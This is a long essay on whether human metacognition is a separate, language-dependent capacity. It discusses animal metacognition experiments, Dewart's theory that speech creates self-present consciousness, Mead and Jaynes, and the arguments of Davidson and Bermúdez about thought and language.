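# Is human metacognition a separate, language-dependent capacity? Reflection, speech and animal sentience

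## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Metacognition is the monitoring or control of one's own mental states, such as noticing that one has forgotten a name, doubting an answer one has just given, or going back to reread a page. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether other animals do it, and some thinkers hold that human metacognition is a new capacity that speech created. On their view, a dog or a monkey may see, feel pain and have desires much as people do, but only a creature with speech becomes aware of its own mind.

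Two cases show where the disagreement lies. In the first, a rhesus monkey sees a picture on a screen and, after a delay, can either take a memory test on it, with a larger reward for a right answer, or decline the test for a smaller, certain reward. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada 2024) reviews experiments in which monkeys tended to decline when their memory was poor and accept when it was good. In the second case, a person names Sydney as the capital of Australia, hears the right answer and remarks, "I thought I knew that, but I was wrong." Both the monkey and the person have responded to a gap in their own knowledge. But the monkey's choice requires only an internal state that varies with the strength of its memory and guides what it does. The person refers to an earlier state of mind, classes it as something they took for knowledge, and compares it with the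 facts.

### Feeling, monitoring and judging

Sentience is the capacity to have felt experiences such as pain, pleasure or seeing red. Some writers use the word only for experiences that feel good or bad, which excludes the neutral sight of a red wall. The wider sense suits a claim about what humans share with other animals, since that claim covers perception as well as pain. In either sense, a dog that burns its paw on a stove and feels the pain is sentient, whether or not it can think about that pain.

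A first-order state is a mental state about the world, such as the belief that food is under the cup. A metarepresentation is a mental state that represents another mental state as a mental state, such as the thought that one used to believe the food was there. In *Comparative Metacognition* (2019), the philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologist David Williams illustrate the difference with thoughts about two lines on a screen. "The left-hand line is longer" is a first-order thought, and "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer" is a higher-order thought, or metarepresentation. They also show that a thought can be about something without classing it as that thing. A walker who sees a shadowy shape in the forest and thinks "that might be dangerous" may be thinking about a bear without thinking of it as a bear. A monkey might likewise respond to the faintness of a memory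 without classing it as a memory.

Researchers have disagreed about whether metacognition has to involve metarepresentation since the word was coined. According to the entry on metacognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Josef Hart demonstrated in 1965 that people can use a feeling of knowing to judge reliably whether they will remember something. In the following decade the child psychologist John Flavell coined "metamemory" and "metacognition" by analogy with "metalanguage", and he understood them as knowledge about one's own mind. Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens later gave an account closer to engineering, in which a meta level keeps a running model of an object level, collects feedback from it (monitoring) and sends commands back to it (control). Flavell's definition makes metacognition a kind of thought about thoughts, but a feedback loop could run in a creature that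 has no such thoughts.

Each definition can settle the question about animals too easily. The philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019) argues in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* that making metacognition second-order by definition turns theory into a matter of definition and harms new research. Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, objects to the broader definition. If any process that controls another counts, he argues, then directing attention is metacognitive too, and the word covers nearly everything the brain's executive systems do. Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, take a middle position, counting control as metacognitive only when it uses a representation of some property of a cognitive process, such as how reliable a perception is. This excludes much ordinary control but leaves open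 what monkeys can do.

The most important division within metacognition is between a procedural and a declarative form. Procedural metacognition works through feelings of certainty or doubt and needs no concept of a mental state. Proust (2018), in *Metacognitive Diversity*, gives the example of trying to recall Mark Twain's original surname. If it does not come at once, a person may feel that it soon will. On Proust's account, cues outside awareness, such as how quickly and easily material comes to mind, produce a conscious feeling, which then guides the decision to keep trying or give up. The person need not think about memory to do this.

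Declarative metacognition is using concepts to judge that one is in a certain mental state, as in "I believe this but may be wrong." It draws on people's beliefs about themselves and the task, so it can override a feeling. For example, a reader who finds a chapter difficult can decide that it is worth the effort anyway. These judgments can also reflect mistaken beliefs picked up from other people. The encyclopedia entry mentions students whose confidence follows the stereotype that men are better at mathematics.

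Other authors draw roughly the same distinction under other names, but they place the boundary slightly differently. *Knowing Ourselves Together* (Heyes, Bang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes implicit from explicit metacognition. For example, a skilled typist's next keystroke comes slightly late after an error (implicit), and the typist can also report the error (explicit). But Heyes and colleagues count conscious feelings of knowing among the products of the explicit kind, whereas Proust treats the same feelings as central to the procedural kind. Shea and colleagues use the terms system 1 and system 2, and their system 1 includes signals that need not be felt, such as how closely a population of neurons agrees about the length of a line. So a finding that animals have "implicit" or "system 1" metacognition does not by itself show that they have feelings of doubt.

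Mindreading is attributing beliefs, desires or knowledge to others or to oneself. For example, someone is mindreading when they watch a colleague search the wrong drawer and conclude that she thinks the keys are there. Chris Frith (2012), in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, describes this as metacognition applied to other people. People can also apply to themselves the concepts they use to understand others, as in "I keep checking the door, so I must be nervous." Declarative metacognition always involves mindreading in the broad sense, since it attributes a mental state to oneself. Whether it uses the same mechanisms as reading other minds is an empirical question.

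"Self-awareness" is the loosest of these terms. It may mean recognising one's own body, knowing oneself as a person with a past, or reflecting on one's own beliefs. It may also mean something much less demanding, which philosophers call pre-reflective self-awareness. This is the awareness of oneself that is part of having an experience, without any separate thought about it. For example, someone who hears a door slam does not need to work out who heard it.

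The thin sense matters because the Canadian philosopher Leslie Dewart (1922–2009), who made one of the boldest claims for speech, meant something close to it. Dewart held that other animals experience their surroundings but that speech adds "self-presence", experience in which the experiencer is also present to their own act of experiencing. Closer To Truth's *Dewart’s Assertive Speech and Self-Presence* stresses that this is not introspection, because the act and its object belong to a single event, with no second act of looking inward. Self-presence is therefore neither procedural nor declarative metacognition, so a monkey's success or failure at declining tests is not direct evidence for or against Dewart's theory.

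### Four claims that usually travel together

The thesis that speech gave humans a new kind of self-awareness contains at least four claims, each of which could be true or false without the others:

1. Animals are sentient.
2. Animals lack metacognition.
3. The difference between humans and other animals here is one of kind.
4. Language produces the difference.

Most parties accept the claim about sentience, at least for mammals and birds. In April 2024 a group of researchers issued the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. Scientific American reported that it found "strong scientific support" for aspects of consciousness in birds and mammals and a "realistic possibility" of it in reptiles, fish, insects and other animals. An opinion article in The Transmitter called the declaration a "broad overstatement" but reported that the number of signatories had grown from about 280 to 480.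 Dewart shared the majority view and did not deny that animal experience has content and feel.

The claim that animals lack metacognition is too crude to test unless we specify the form of metacognition and the species. It is at least two claims, because an animal might have the procedural form without the declarative one. The evidence also varies by species. The psychologist Robert Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, finds good evidence in rhesus monkeys and comparatively strong evidence in rats, but weaker evidence in capuchin monkeys, pigeons and dogs. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their own cognitive processes. There is no such consensus that any animal has declarative metacognition, and Shea and colleagues think system 2 metacognition is probably unique to humans.

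A difference is one of kind when one side has a capacity or mechanism that the other lacks, not merely more of the same. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the difference between the minds of humans and other higher animals, though great, is "one of degree and not of kind", and the primatologist Frans de Waal defended a similar view in recent decades. Failing a test does not establish that an animal lacks a capacity. For example, capuchins seldom declined hard trials until experimenters made guessing riskier. A difference of kind also need not be innate. Heyes and colleagues point out that teaching people to read adapts brain mechanisms that evolved for recognising small objects. A literate person has a mechanism that an illiterate person lacks, but the difference is not due to a gene for reading. If declarative metacognition resembles reading, humans could differ in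 kind from other animals because of what they learn.

The remaining part of the claim is that language caused the break. Carruthers accepts a sharp break between humans and other animals but denies that language made it, giving the main role to mindreading. Another possible view is that language widened a gap that already existed. Danón (2026), in *Animal Thought*, lists the American philosopher Donald Davidson among those for whom genuine rational thinking requires the ability to reflect on one's thoughts and correct them. Davidson denied animals more than Dewart did, arguing that a creature without language has no beliefs at all. On his view, animals lack many first-order states as well as thoughts about them.

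### Three ways of needing language

Metacognition may depend on language for its origin, if it could not have evolved in a species without language. It may depend on language for its acquisition, if a person cannot develop it without learning a language. Or it may depend on language for its use, if a person needs words, spoken or silent, each time they reflect. A person could need speech to learn to reflect but not to reflect afterwards, just as a child may need stabilisers only while learning to ride a bicycle.

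Each kind of dependence requires different evidence. Evidence about origin comes from animals and evolutionary history. If one species without language judged its own beliefs, that would show that such judgment can evolve without language. The lack of any such species would prove much less, because humans also differ from their relatives in other ways, such as how much they learn from one another. Evidence about acquisition comes from young children and from people who learned a first language late, chiefly deaf children whose families could not sign. The question there is whether monitoring appears before words do, and which parts of it appear only after them. Dependence for use concerns adults who already have the capacity. The best evidence comes from people with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, and from studies of inner speech, the silent talking to oneself that accompanies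 much thinking. A patient with almost no language who still knew when an answer was wrong would be strong evidence against dependence for use, but would reveal little about acquisition, because the patient had been a speaker for decades before the injury.

The distinction matters for assessing Dewart's theory. *The Philosophical Question of the Origin and Development of Human Nature*, a summary of the opening chapter of Dewart's book, says that conscious life began in the species with the arrival of speech, and that each generation passes on the potential for it by teaching its children to speak. On this view, conscious life depends on speech for its origin and acquisition. But Closer To Truth describes the mature form of self-presence as involving no words or signs, so Dewart does not seem committed to dependence for use. Evidence from aphasia that would count against a theory of reflection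 as inner speech might therefore not count against Dewart's.

Heyes and colleagues propose that people learn explicit metacognition from one another, building on a core capacity for implicit metacognition that infants may inherit. This cultural learning does not have to involve words. People also learn from others how to stand and speak when they are sure, and three-year-olds can express confidence by choosing among pictures. Heyes and colleagues leave open whether explicit metacognition requires language.

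"Language" can mean several things. It can mean vocal speech, but Dewart rightly counted signing as well, since a fluent signer has a full language without using the voice. It can mean any system of learned symbols, in which case chimpanzees trained to use symbols have a little of it. Subias and colleagues describe such chimpanzees being asked to name an item in a closed box; the animals checked inside first when they did not know what it held. It can also mean symbols used in thought, either the words of inner speech or a sentence-like code in the brain that some philosophers suppose a creature could have without ever learning a public language. If the thesis uses this last sense, it no longer concerns speech, and studies of deaf children or patients with aphasia cannot test it directly.

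Here too, a definition can settle the question in advance. Subias and colleagues, summarising the literature, describe declarative metacognition as attributing mental states "in a language-based manner". Taken literally, this means that animals without language lack it by definition. Defining it by concepts instead leaves the role of language open to investigation.

The main positions differ less over what monkeys do than over where the human difference comes from.

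| Position | Held by | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| Language makes the break | Dewart, Davidson | Speech gives humans what other animals lack: self-presence for Dewart, belief and thought about belief for Davidson |
| There is a break, but mindreading makes it | Carruthers | People know their own minds by turning on themselves the ability they use to understand others |
| Culture builds explicit metacognition on an animal base | Heyes, Shea, Frith | Many animals monitor themselves implicitly; people learn from one another to do it explicitly |
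| The difference is one of degree | Darwin, de Waal | Human reflection extends abilities that other animals have in smaller measure |

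## Dewart's theory that speech produces conscious experience

Leslie Dewart's *Evolution and Consciousness* (1989) makes the fullest case that speech created the conscious human mind. Dewart taught philosophy at the University of Toronto and first became known as a radical Catholic thinker. In *The Future of Belief* (1966) he urged Christians to rid their doctrine of the Greek philosophy it had absorbed. He later left Catholicism, but his effort to reform Christian doctrine shaped the 1989 book, which moves from hominids learning to talk to a diagnosis of the world's religions.

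### Experience that is present to itself

Dewart used the word "conscious" only for self-present experience. In his sense, a deer that smells a wolf feels something but is not conscious, whereas a person who smells smoke is also present to their own smelling.

For Dewart, the object still determines what a person perceives. "If I look at an apple, I do not see a pear," he wrote. The person contributes the conscious quality of the experience, which comes from what Dewart called assertiveness. To assert, in this sense, is to originate a statement about one's experience and not merely to register what is there. A person who calls out "Smoke!" vouches for the smoke, whereas a smoke detector only registers it. Closer To Truth quotes Dewart's comparison with a witness who testifies "to the best of his knowledge and belief" and so takes responsibility for being the source of the statement.

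### How speaking changes the speaker

Dewart's account of the mechanism starts with animal signals. Suppose an animal cries out at a leopard and its companions run. The animal has goals and its cry has an effect. But according to Dewart, it does not experience the cry as a means to that effect, so its signalling and goal-seeking remain unconnected in its experience.

According to *The Emergence of Consciousness*, a set of notes on that chapter of the book, hominids began to connect them when they discovered that their signals had effects. They were good at spotting regularities. An individual who sometimes gave the cry and sometimes heard it could match their own cry with everyone else's, and notice that others reacted to it just as they themselves reacted to the cries of others. Proprioception, the sense of one's own body from within, also let them feel themselves striving to communicate.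 By combining this feeling with the discovery that cries have effects, they came to experience a cry as carrying out their own purpose.

According to Dewart, speakers experience both that their signals produce effects (efficient causality) and that they signal in order to produce those effects (final causality). He calls an act that joins the two assertive, and he counts any communication with this assertiveness as speech.

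Speech then affects the speaker. Someone who calls out "Leopard!" sees the leopard and also hears themselves announce it. Because the sight and the words have the same content, the speaker becomes aware of the experience as their own. At this stage, self-presence depended on the voice and lasted only while the person was speaking.

In Dewart's account, people who talked aloud when nobody was there eventually learned to imagine the sounds instead. He held that thought is this silent speech, which reverses the usual view that we first have thoughts and then put them into words. Because silent speech is quicker and freer than talking, people could tell themselves about far more of what they experienced. In time they learned to have experiences assertively without any words, much as a learner driver who talks through each gear change can later do it silently with the same control. Dewart described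 this mature form of consciousness as "not communicative at all" yet "supremely assertive".

Dewart reached these stages largely by analysing present-day speech and consciousness and working backwards. They are therefore a hypothesis about how consciousness could have arisen, and its plausibility depends on whether each stage would produce the next.

### Personal identity, and inheritance without genes

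Dewart thought that early speech was non-thematic. Someone who shouts "Danger!" supplies a thesis (what is asserted), while the situation supplies the theme (what the assertion is about). In thematic speech, such as "The river floods in spring", the speaker supplies both and can therefore talk about things that are absent, past or only possible. *The Nature of Speech*, a set of notes on an earlier chapter, links non-thematic speech to conscious sensation and thematic speech to understanding, which it treats as two levels of consciousness.

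Thematic speech also lets people tell stories in which they appear, and Dewart traced personal identity to this. He thought that people have to make their own identity, using the categories and stories of their culture, rather than being born with one. He called this process self-definition and thought that people also become free through it. According to *The Emergence of the Self-Defining Consciousness*, he thought that the need for a meaningful identity could outweigh even the drive to survive, and he used this need to explain some suicides.

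Dewart claimed that speech has two effects, which we should assess separately. Any speech, even a shouted warning, makes experience self-present, but only thematic speech allows people to say what kind of person they are or what they used to believe. The second effect is much closer to declarative metacognition, since "I believed the food was there" has both a theme and a thesis. Someone could accept that people need sentences to describe their past beliefs and still doubt that they need a language to be present to their own experience.

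Dewart held that natural selection produced speech, and that speech then produced consciousness in each speaker. He did not think that consciousness required a new gene or organ. He compared it to dancing an Irish jig, which people have to learn, and contrasted it with an impala's speed. *The Generation of Consciousness by Speech* describes speech as a new form of heredity, through which people pass on the ability to experience consciously. It follows that a baby who has not begun to learn language feels hunger and warmth but is not yet conscious in Dewart's sense.

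According to the *Glossary of Terms* that accompanies the chapter notes, Dewart cited feral children, who grew up with little or no human contact, as evidence that consciousness is acquired. This evidence is weak because such children lacked care, company and often adequate food as well as speech, and some may have had disabilities before they were abandoned. We cannot tell which of these factors contributed to their difficulties.

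### Absent-mindedness

Dewart also believed consciousness can develop badly. A person who says "The flower is red" may think they are repeating a fact that reality has already declared, and fail to experience the assertion as their own. Dewart called this absent-mindedness. He associated it with Indo-European languages and Sumerian, whose speakers join subject and predicate with a verb meaning "to be". He said speakers of many other languages put the two side by side, as in the Indonesian "Flower this, red", and remain more aware that they are the ones asserting. He thought absent-minded cultures came to believe in an absolute reality beyond ordinary experience, and counted Greek philosophy, Hinduism, Christianity, Islam and modern scientific secularism among the results.

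This is the weakest part of the theory. Russian is an Indo-European language, yet its speakers normally leave out "to be" in the present tense, while Finnish and Basque are not Indo-European and have such a verb. Dewart anticipated the second kind of counterexample and said it would count neither for nor against his thesis, because what matters is the cultural pattern that goes with the grammar. But then the grammar provides little evidence for the pattern. The notes on this chapter, *The Emergence of the Self-Defining Consciousness in Variant Forms*, also include the claim that speakers without this blind spot did not develop phonetic writing. But speakers of Semitic languages invented the alphabet, and Dewart put two Semitic languages, Hebrew and pre-Islamic Arabic, in the group without the blind spot.

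None of this affects the claim that speech makes experience self-present, which could be true even if every culture were equally absent-minded. Dewart's sympathisers make a similar separation in the Closer To Truth summary, which they largely wrote. They concede that the division of cultures is an empirical claim open to scrutiny, and hold that the core of the theory does not wholly depend on it. When Pikkarainen traced the climate crisis to absent-mindedness in *Education, Consciousness and Negative Feedback* (2021), a referee objected in a report published with the paper that the notion could not explain so much. Pikkarainen agreed to call it one source of the crisis instead of the source.

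### Mead and Jaynes

The American philosopher George Herbert Mead (1863–1931) had already argued that people acquire a self by hearing themselves talk. In *The Mechanism of Social Consciousness* (1912), he pointed out that we hear our own voice much as our neighbours do, though we cannot see our own frown as they see it. A speaker can therefore respond to their own words as another person would. In *Mind Self and Society*, which editors compiled posthumously from lecture notes and manuscripts, Mead says that asking someone to fetch a chair for a visitor arouses the same tendency in the speaker, who gets up and fetches it if the other person is slow.

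Mead did not think that hearing oneself was enough to produce a self. A parrot hears itself, but it has no other selves in its world on which to model its own. A child learns to recognise other people as selves before treating itself as one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead* explains that acquiring a full self requires taking the point of view of a whole organised group, which Mead called the generalized other, and not only imagining one other person's response. Similarly, players in a ball game have to know how every position relates to their own.

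Dewart held that we are present to our own acts as we perform them, and he wanted to explain this self-presence through speech. Mead called the self that we know the "me", and wrote that it "is a man's reply to his own talk". The "I" that does the replying is never available to itself while it acts, because we know our responses only afterwards, as memories. On his account, we seem to be aware of ourselves as we act because a running commentary from the "me" follows so closely behind. If Mead is right, speech lets people reflect on themselves, but the self-presence that Dewart wanted to explain is an illusion.

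The psychologist Julian Jaynes dated consciousness far later than Dewart did. In *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* (1976), he argued that people built it out of language around the end of the second millennium BC, using metaphors that let them imagine an inner space in which an "I" looks around and narrates. Before then, he thought, people in the early civilisations followed hallucinated voices that they took for gods, as the heroes of the *Iliad* seem to do. On this view language is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, since people had talked for tens of thousands of years without being conscious.

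Dewart held that everyone who speaks is conscious, including the early Greeks. He thought they were not conscious of being conscious, but he took the fact that they interpreted human nature at all as evidence that they were conscious. The philosopher Ned Block made a related criticism of Jaynes, arguing that old texts may record a change in people's theories about their minds rather than in the minds themselves. Dewart's position avoids this problem, but it places the origin of consciousness in prehistory, before there were texts to check it against.

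### Does speech presuppose what it is meant to create?

Dewart's account of the origin of speech seems to be circular. Communication counts as speech only if the communicator experiences their signals as effective and purposeful. But speech is also supposed to bring about awareness of one's own communicating. If hominids already had this awareness, speech did not create it, and if they lacked it, it is hard to see how they could have begun to speak.

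Noticing an effect does not require awareness of one's own mind. A rat can learn that pressing a lever brings food, and a hominid could similarly learn that crying out makes others run. In this report's terms, noticing such an effect is a first-order state. But Dewart then has to explain why cries led to consciousness when levers and stone tools did not.

Dewart's explanation was empathy, according to *The Aptness of Communication for Mediating the Emergence of Consciousness*, a set of notes on the book's appendix. A hominid chipping flint sees the stone change but cannot experience the blow from the flint's side, but a hominid who cries out can experience the effect from the hearer's side because it has been a hearer too.

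Empathy might mean only that hearing one's own cry arouses some of the same impulse to run. This requires no idea of other minds, but it is too common to explain why only humans speak. Mead described birds responding to their own notes as they respond to those of other birds, and he did not think this gave birds selves. Empathy might instead mean understanding what the hearer takes the cry to mean. That would explain much more, but it is mindreading, and it would already be in place before speech began. Carruthers's view that mindreading came first would then fit the story better than Dewart's own view. Mead faces a similar difficulty because his account of language assumes that we can anticipate other people's responses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

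Dewart's best reply is that the change was gradual. The *Glossary of Terms* quotes him as saying that pre-human experience was becoming "inchoatively self-present" before consciousness had appeared. A slight sense that one's signals had an effect could have improved communication, and better communication could have strengthened that sense, just as crude hammers can be used to make better ones. This avoids the circle. But it also means that speech strengthened a self-presence that had already begun, which makes a sharp difference between humans and other animals harder to defend.

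The problem is less serious for children, who learn from people who already speak. But according to the appendix notes, each child must ultimately discover cause and purpose in communication for itself. Babies commonly point at things they can't yet name to get an adult to fetch them, so children too seem to have some grasp of the effects of communication before they have words.

### Signers, who do not hear themselves

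Dewart thought that speech probably began with the voice. *The Emergence of Consciousness* gives two reasons: people can control their vocal sounds only by hearing them, and a vocal signal reaches the speaker and the listener in the same form. The first claim is too strong, since adults who lose their hearing can usually still speak intelligibly. The second does distinguish speech from signing, because signers feel their hands from the inside and see them from behind, while the person they are addressing sees them from the front.

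Dewart nevertheless accepted signing as speech, because signers assert things just as speakers do. Mead also wrote that any gesture could build a self if it affected the person making it as it affected others, and he cited the gestures of deaf people as proof. But he doubted that humans would ever have become aware of themselves as selves if they had not first been able to talk to themselves, and he thought sign languages had developed out of vocal ones. Deaf people have in fact created sign languages without first learning a spoken one.

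Extending the theory to signers makes it more plausible but removes one of its more specific claims. If a deaf child becomes fully conscious by signing, then hearing one's own voice is unnecessary, and assertive communication must produce consciousness in some other way. The voice might still have mattered historically, but Dewart would then have to explain why early humans could not have begun by signing.

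### What would count against the theory

Reviewers in several fields noticed the book. In 1991 Frank Dance reviewed it for the *Quarterly Journal of Speech*, and *Studies in Religion* published three commentaries under the title *Leslie Dewart's "Evolution and Consciousness"* (1991). Writing in the Canadian philosophy journal *Dialogue*, Armour (1991) drew attention to Dewart's method. Dewart described phenomenology, the study of experience as people live it, as "at bottom no more and no less than a radical empiricism". Armour observed that Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, does not appear in the book's index. The book was never widely read, and Pikkarainen called Dewart's work "poorly-known" thirty years later.

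The method makes the theory difficult to test. Anyone who examines their own experience and reports on it already has a language, so this kind of study cannot show what experience is like without one. Dewart gave observers no way to tell whether a creature that does not speak is present to its own experience. He also said that some readers would not find his description of self-presence "instantaneously crystal clear", and he blamed their absent-mindedness, which lets him treat disagreement as a sign of inattention.

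His premise that an animal does not experience its signal as a means is easier to check. Primatologists report that wild chimpanzees often gesture, wait for a response, and repeat the gesture or try another if none comes. This looks like using a signal as a means to an end, although behaviour alone does not show how the chimpanzee experiences it. If chimpanzees do connect their signals with their goals, Dewart would have to count their gestures as speech or accept that this connection is not enough to produce consciousness.

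People who first learned a language as adults could provide another test, if they can describe their lives beforehand. A credible memory of being present to one's own experience before learning any language would contradict Dewart's theory, but he could reply that the person had reshaped the memory using words learned later.

Many philosophers in the phenomenological tradition hold that every felt experience already includes some awareness of itself. On their view, the deer that smells a wolf is self-present without speaking, so speech is not needed to explain self-presence. Dewart needs an argument that experience can be felt without being present to itself, and his account of how speech began does not include one.

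## Philosophical arguments that thinking about thoughts requires language

René Descartes argued that speech separates humans from animals more than three centuries before Dewart, but he treated it as evidence of thought and not as its cause. Bremer's *Animal Sentience* opens with the letter in which Descartes made this argument to the English philosopher Henry More in February 1649. Animals, he wrote, show anger, fear and hunger by voice or movement, but nobody has seen one use a word or sign to express "pure thought". All humans do so, including those who are mad and those who have no tongue or vocal organs. He concluded that speech is "the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body". Descartes added that he was denying animals thought, not life, and not sensation so far as it depends on a bodily organ. The argument has a gap, because a silent person still thinks, and an animal might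 also think without being able to show it. To conclude from animals' lack of speech that they do not think, or more narrowly that they do not think about their thoughts, we need a reason to believe that the thinking depends on speech.

### Davidson on belief and surprise

Donald Davidson tried to supply that reason in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982). He used "thoughts" to mean propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, hoping or fearing that something is the case. He accepted that a creature without such attitudes could still tell colours and sounds apart, learn skills and change its behaviour to survive.

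Davidson took his best-known example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a neighbour's cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple instead, but the dog does not notice and barks up at the oak. Malcolm thought that someone watching could rightly say, "He thinks the cat went up that oak." Davidson asked what exactly the dog thinks. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight and the tree the cat climbed last time. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree, or up the tree it climbed last time? A person could believe one of these things without believing the other, and could tell us which. It is hard to see what would settle the question in the dog's case.

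Davidson argued that even if we say only that the dog believes, of that particular tree, that the cat went up it, the dog would still have to think of the tree in some way. To think of it as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. There is no fixed list of required beliefs, but a creature with none of them has no belief about trees.

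This may show only that our words are too rich for the dog's thought. The dog might class the oak with other things that cats climb, and we have no word for exactly that class. Glock concludes that animals can have simple thoughts, although our words for those thoughts carry connections that go beyond anything the animals do. Davidson himself said that these considerations suggested only that there could not be much thought without language. He also conceded that we often have no better way to explain an animal's behaviour than to credit it with beliefs and desires, but he denied that this proves the animal has them. Someone who knew nothing about engineering could be justified in explaining the path of a heat-seeking missile by its desire to destroy an aeroplane, and still be wrong.

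Davidson's main argument has three premises:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has a language.

It follows that a creature without a language has no propositional attitudes. The premise that other attitudes require beliefs is the least controversial, since a dog can hardly fear that the cat has escaped without believing anything about the cat.

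Davidson used surprise to argue that believers need the concept of belief. Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. He might be startled without having any beliefs, but he cannot be surprised unless he believed something. Davidson thought that a change of belief was not enough for surprise, because the man must also be aware of the contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, and so must have a belief about a belief. He held that anyone with a general stock of beliefs must be open to surprise of this sort. Malcolm had allowed that a dog without language can believe the cat is up the oak, and thought that language was necessary only for being aware of believing it.

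Davidson's appeal to surprise seems to make his view testable, since surprise shows in behaviour. Roskies's *Davidson on Believers* (2015) discusses experiments on infants. Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, hid it behind a screen and then put a second toy behind the screen. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy. Roskies concludes that creatures without language can be surprised when the world does not match their representation of it.

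However, longer looking does not establish surprise in Davidson's sense, so the infant findings do not directly refute him. An infant who expects two toys and sees one could respond to the mismatch without thinking that its earlier expectation was false, just as Davidson's man might merely be startled by his empty pocket.

But this defence leaves his premise unsupported. If surprise is just a reaction to the unexpected, creatures without language can be surprised. If it is a judgement that one's earlier belief was false, the coin example does not show that every believer must be capable of it. A child who thinks the coin is in a pocket, finds the pocket empty and starts searching the floor seems to have had a belief and dropped it. It is also unclear whether chimpanzees that change their choice when better evidence appears must judge their earlier belief false.

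Davidson could answer that a belief must be able to be false, so a believer must have some grasp of falsity. But a map can be wrong without containing any concept of error, and a dog's memory of where the cat went might likewise be wrong in a way that we can recognize even if the dog cannot. Much also depends on how we define belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, David Hume defined belief as a lively idea associated with a sensory experience, and he thought it obvious that animals have thought and reason.

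Roskies raises a further difficulty by asking what "the concept of belief" means. It might mean the ability measured by the standard false-belief test, which is the ability to predict that someone who did not see an object being moved will look for it in the old place. Many psychologists think children gain this ability at about four. But two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. Other psychologists think that the standard test is too hard for infants but that infants already understand false beliefs. If so, the concept of belief comes before language. Roskies also considers a weaker meaning, in which having the concept only requires understanding that the world may differ from how one takes it to be. She argues that Davidson's argument works only if the meaning shifts between premises.

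### Triangulation

Davidson argued that because beliefs can be true or false, anyone who has the concept of belief must have some idea of objective truth, of how things are regardless of what anyone thinks. He used an analogy from surveying to explain how a creature could acquire this idea. A person fixed to one spot could tell the direction of an object but not its distance. Someone who can move can sight the object from both ends of a baseline and work out where it is. Davidson thought that two creatures can similarly gain the idea of an objective world by responding to the same object and to each other, with language as the baseline between them.

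Murphy's *Donald Davidson*, a set of course notes, illustrates this with two monkeys that scream at lions. In poor light, one of them responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other sees both the lion and the wrong response, and so encounters an example of a mistake. A lone monkey could also misjudge a lion, but on Davidson's view it could never learn that mistakes exist.

The example also shows that the premise is weak, because these monkeys have alarm calls but no language. Roskies objects that triangulation does not require speech, since two creatures could triangulate by acting together. She adds that a creature must already recognise its partner as part of the external world, so it cannot get the idea of an external world from triangulating. Davidson could reply that conversation involves something the monkeys lack, because two people who disagree about whether a lion is there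 must have the same proposition in mind and the same idea of truth. This is a good reason to think that conversation is enough for the idea of objective truth, but Davidson needed to show that it is necessary. He admitted that he did not know how to show this and said only that he had no idea how else anyone could arrive at the concept. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) describes Davidson's defence of the argument's premises as "overly compressed and unconvincing".

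Ludwig points out in *Triangulation Triangulated* that Davidson also used triangulation to explain how a thought comes to be about one thing instead of another. When a dog barks at a cat, the cat, the light reaching the dog's eye, the pattern on its retina and the signals to its brain all help cause the bark. To explain why the dog's state is about the cat and not the retinal pattern, Davidson appealed to a second observer, who responds to the same cat but not to the pattern on the dog's retina. On his view, the cat is the common cause of their similar responses, and that common cause fixes what the responses are about.

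In *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, Montminy argues that triangulation does not solve the ambiguity problem, because two creatures could still be responding to patterns of stimulation at their own senses. He also argues that Davidson's reasons show at most that a thinker must be capable of triangulating. If so, a creature that had always lived alone might have thoughts, provided it could have communicated with another creature if they had met.

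Davidson claimed that a thinker must have a language. He denied that each thought depends on a sentence that expresses it, and he saw no reason to hold that we cannot think what we cannot say. His argument from triangulation supports a weaker claim, since it concerns how a creature gets the idea of truth. If the argument succeeded, it would show that a creature needs language to acquire that idea, but it gives no reason to think that a speaker who lost language to a stroke would lose the idea too.

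### Bermúdez on holding a thought in mind

Unlike Davidson, José Luis Bermúdez argued in *Thinking without Words* (2003) that infants and animals think, and that their thinking can be surprisingly rich. But he held that they cannot think about thoughts, which includes attributing beliefs to others, wanting to have different desires, and considering whether the evidence supports a conclusion. In *The Limits of Thinking Without Words* (2007), he says that a thought can become the object of another thought only if it has a suitable vehicle, something that carries its content as a sentence or a picture might.

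Bernués and Jorba (2025), in *Bermúdez's view on inner speech*, set out the argument in nine steps, which reduce to these:

1. To reflect on a thought is consciously to make it the object of another thought.
2. The thought must therefore appear in consciousness in some form, either words or images.
3. That form must reveal how the thought is built up from its parts.
4. Sentences reveal this structure, but images do not.
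5. Sentences in an unconscious language of thought cannot do the job, because we have no conscious access to them.

Only sentences of a natural language remain. Bermúdez thinks we usually experience them as inner speech, though he allows that we could also say them aloud, write them down or picture them written.

The argument covers only conscious reflection, so it still allows animals many abilities. In *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation* (2026), Bermúdez says that each kind of thinking about thoughts has simpler counterparts. A chimpanzee might understand that a rival can see some food without attributing a belief to the rival. An animal that finds one of two cups empty might go straight to the other without having the concepts "or" and "not". A monkey that declines a memory test because it feels doubt would also be consistent with his view. In effect, he denies animals conscious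 declarative metacognition but leaves open whether they have the procedural kind.

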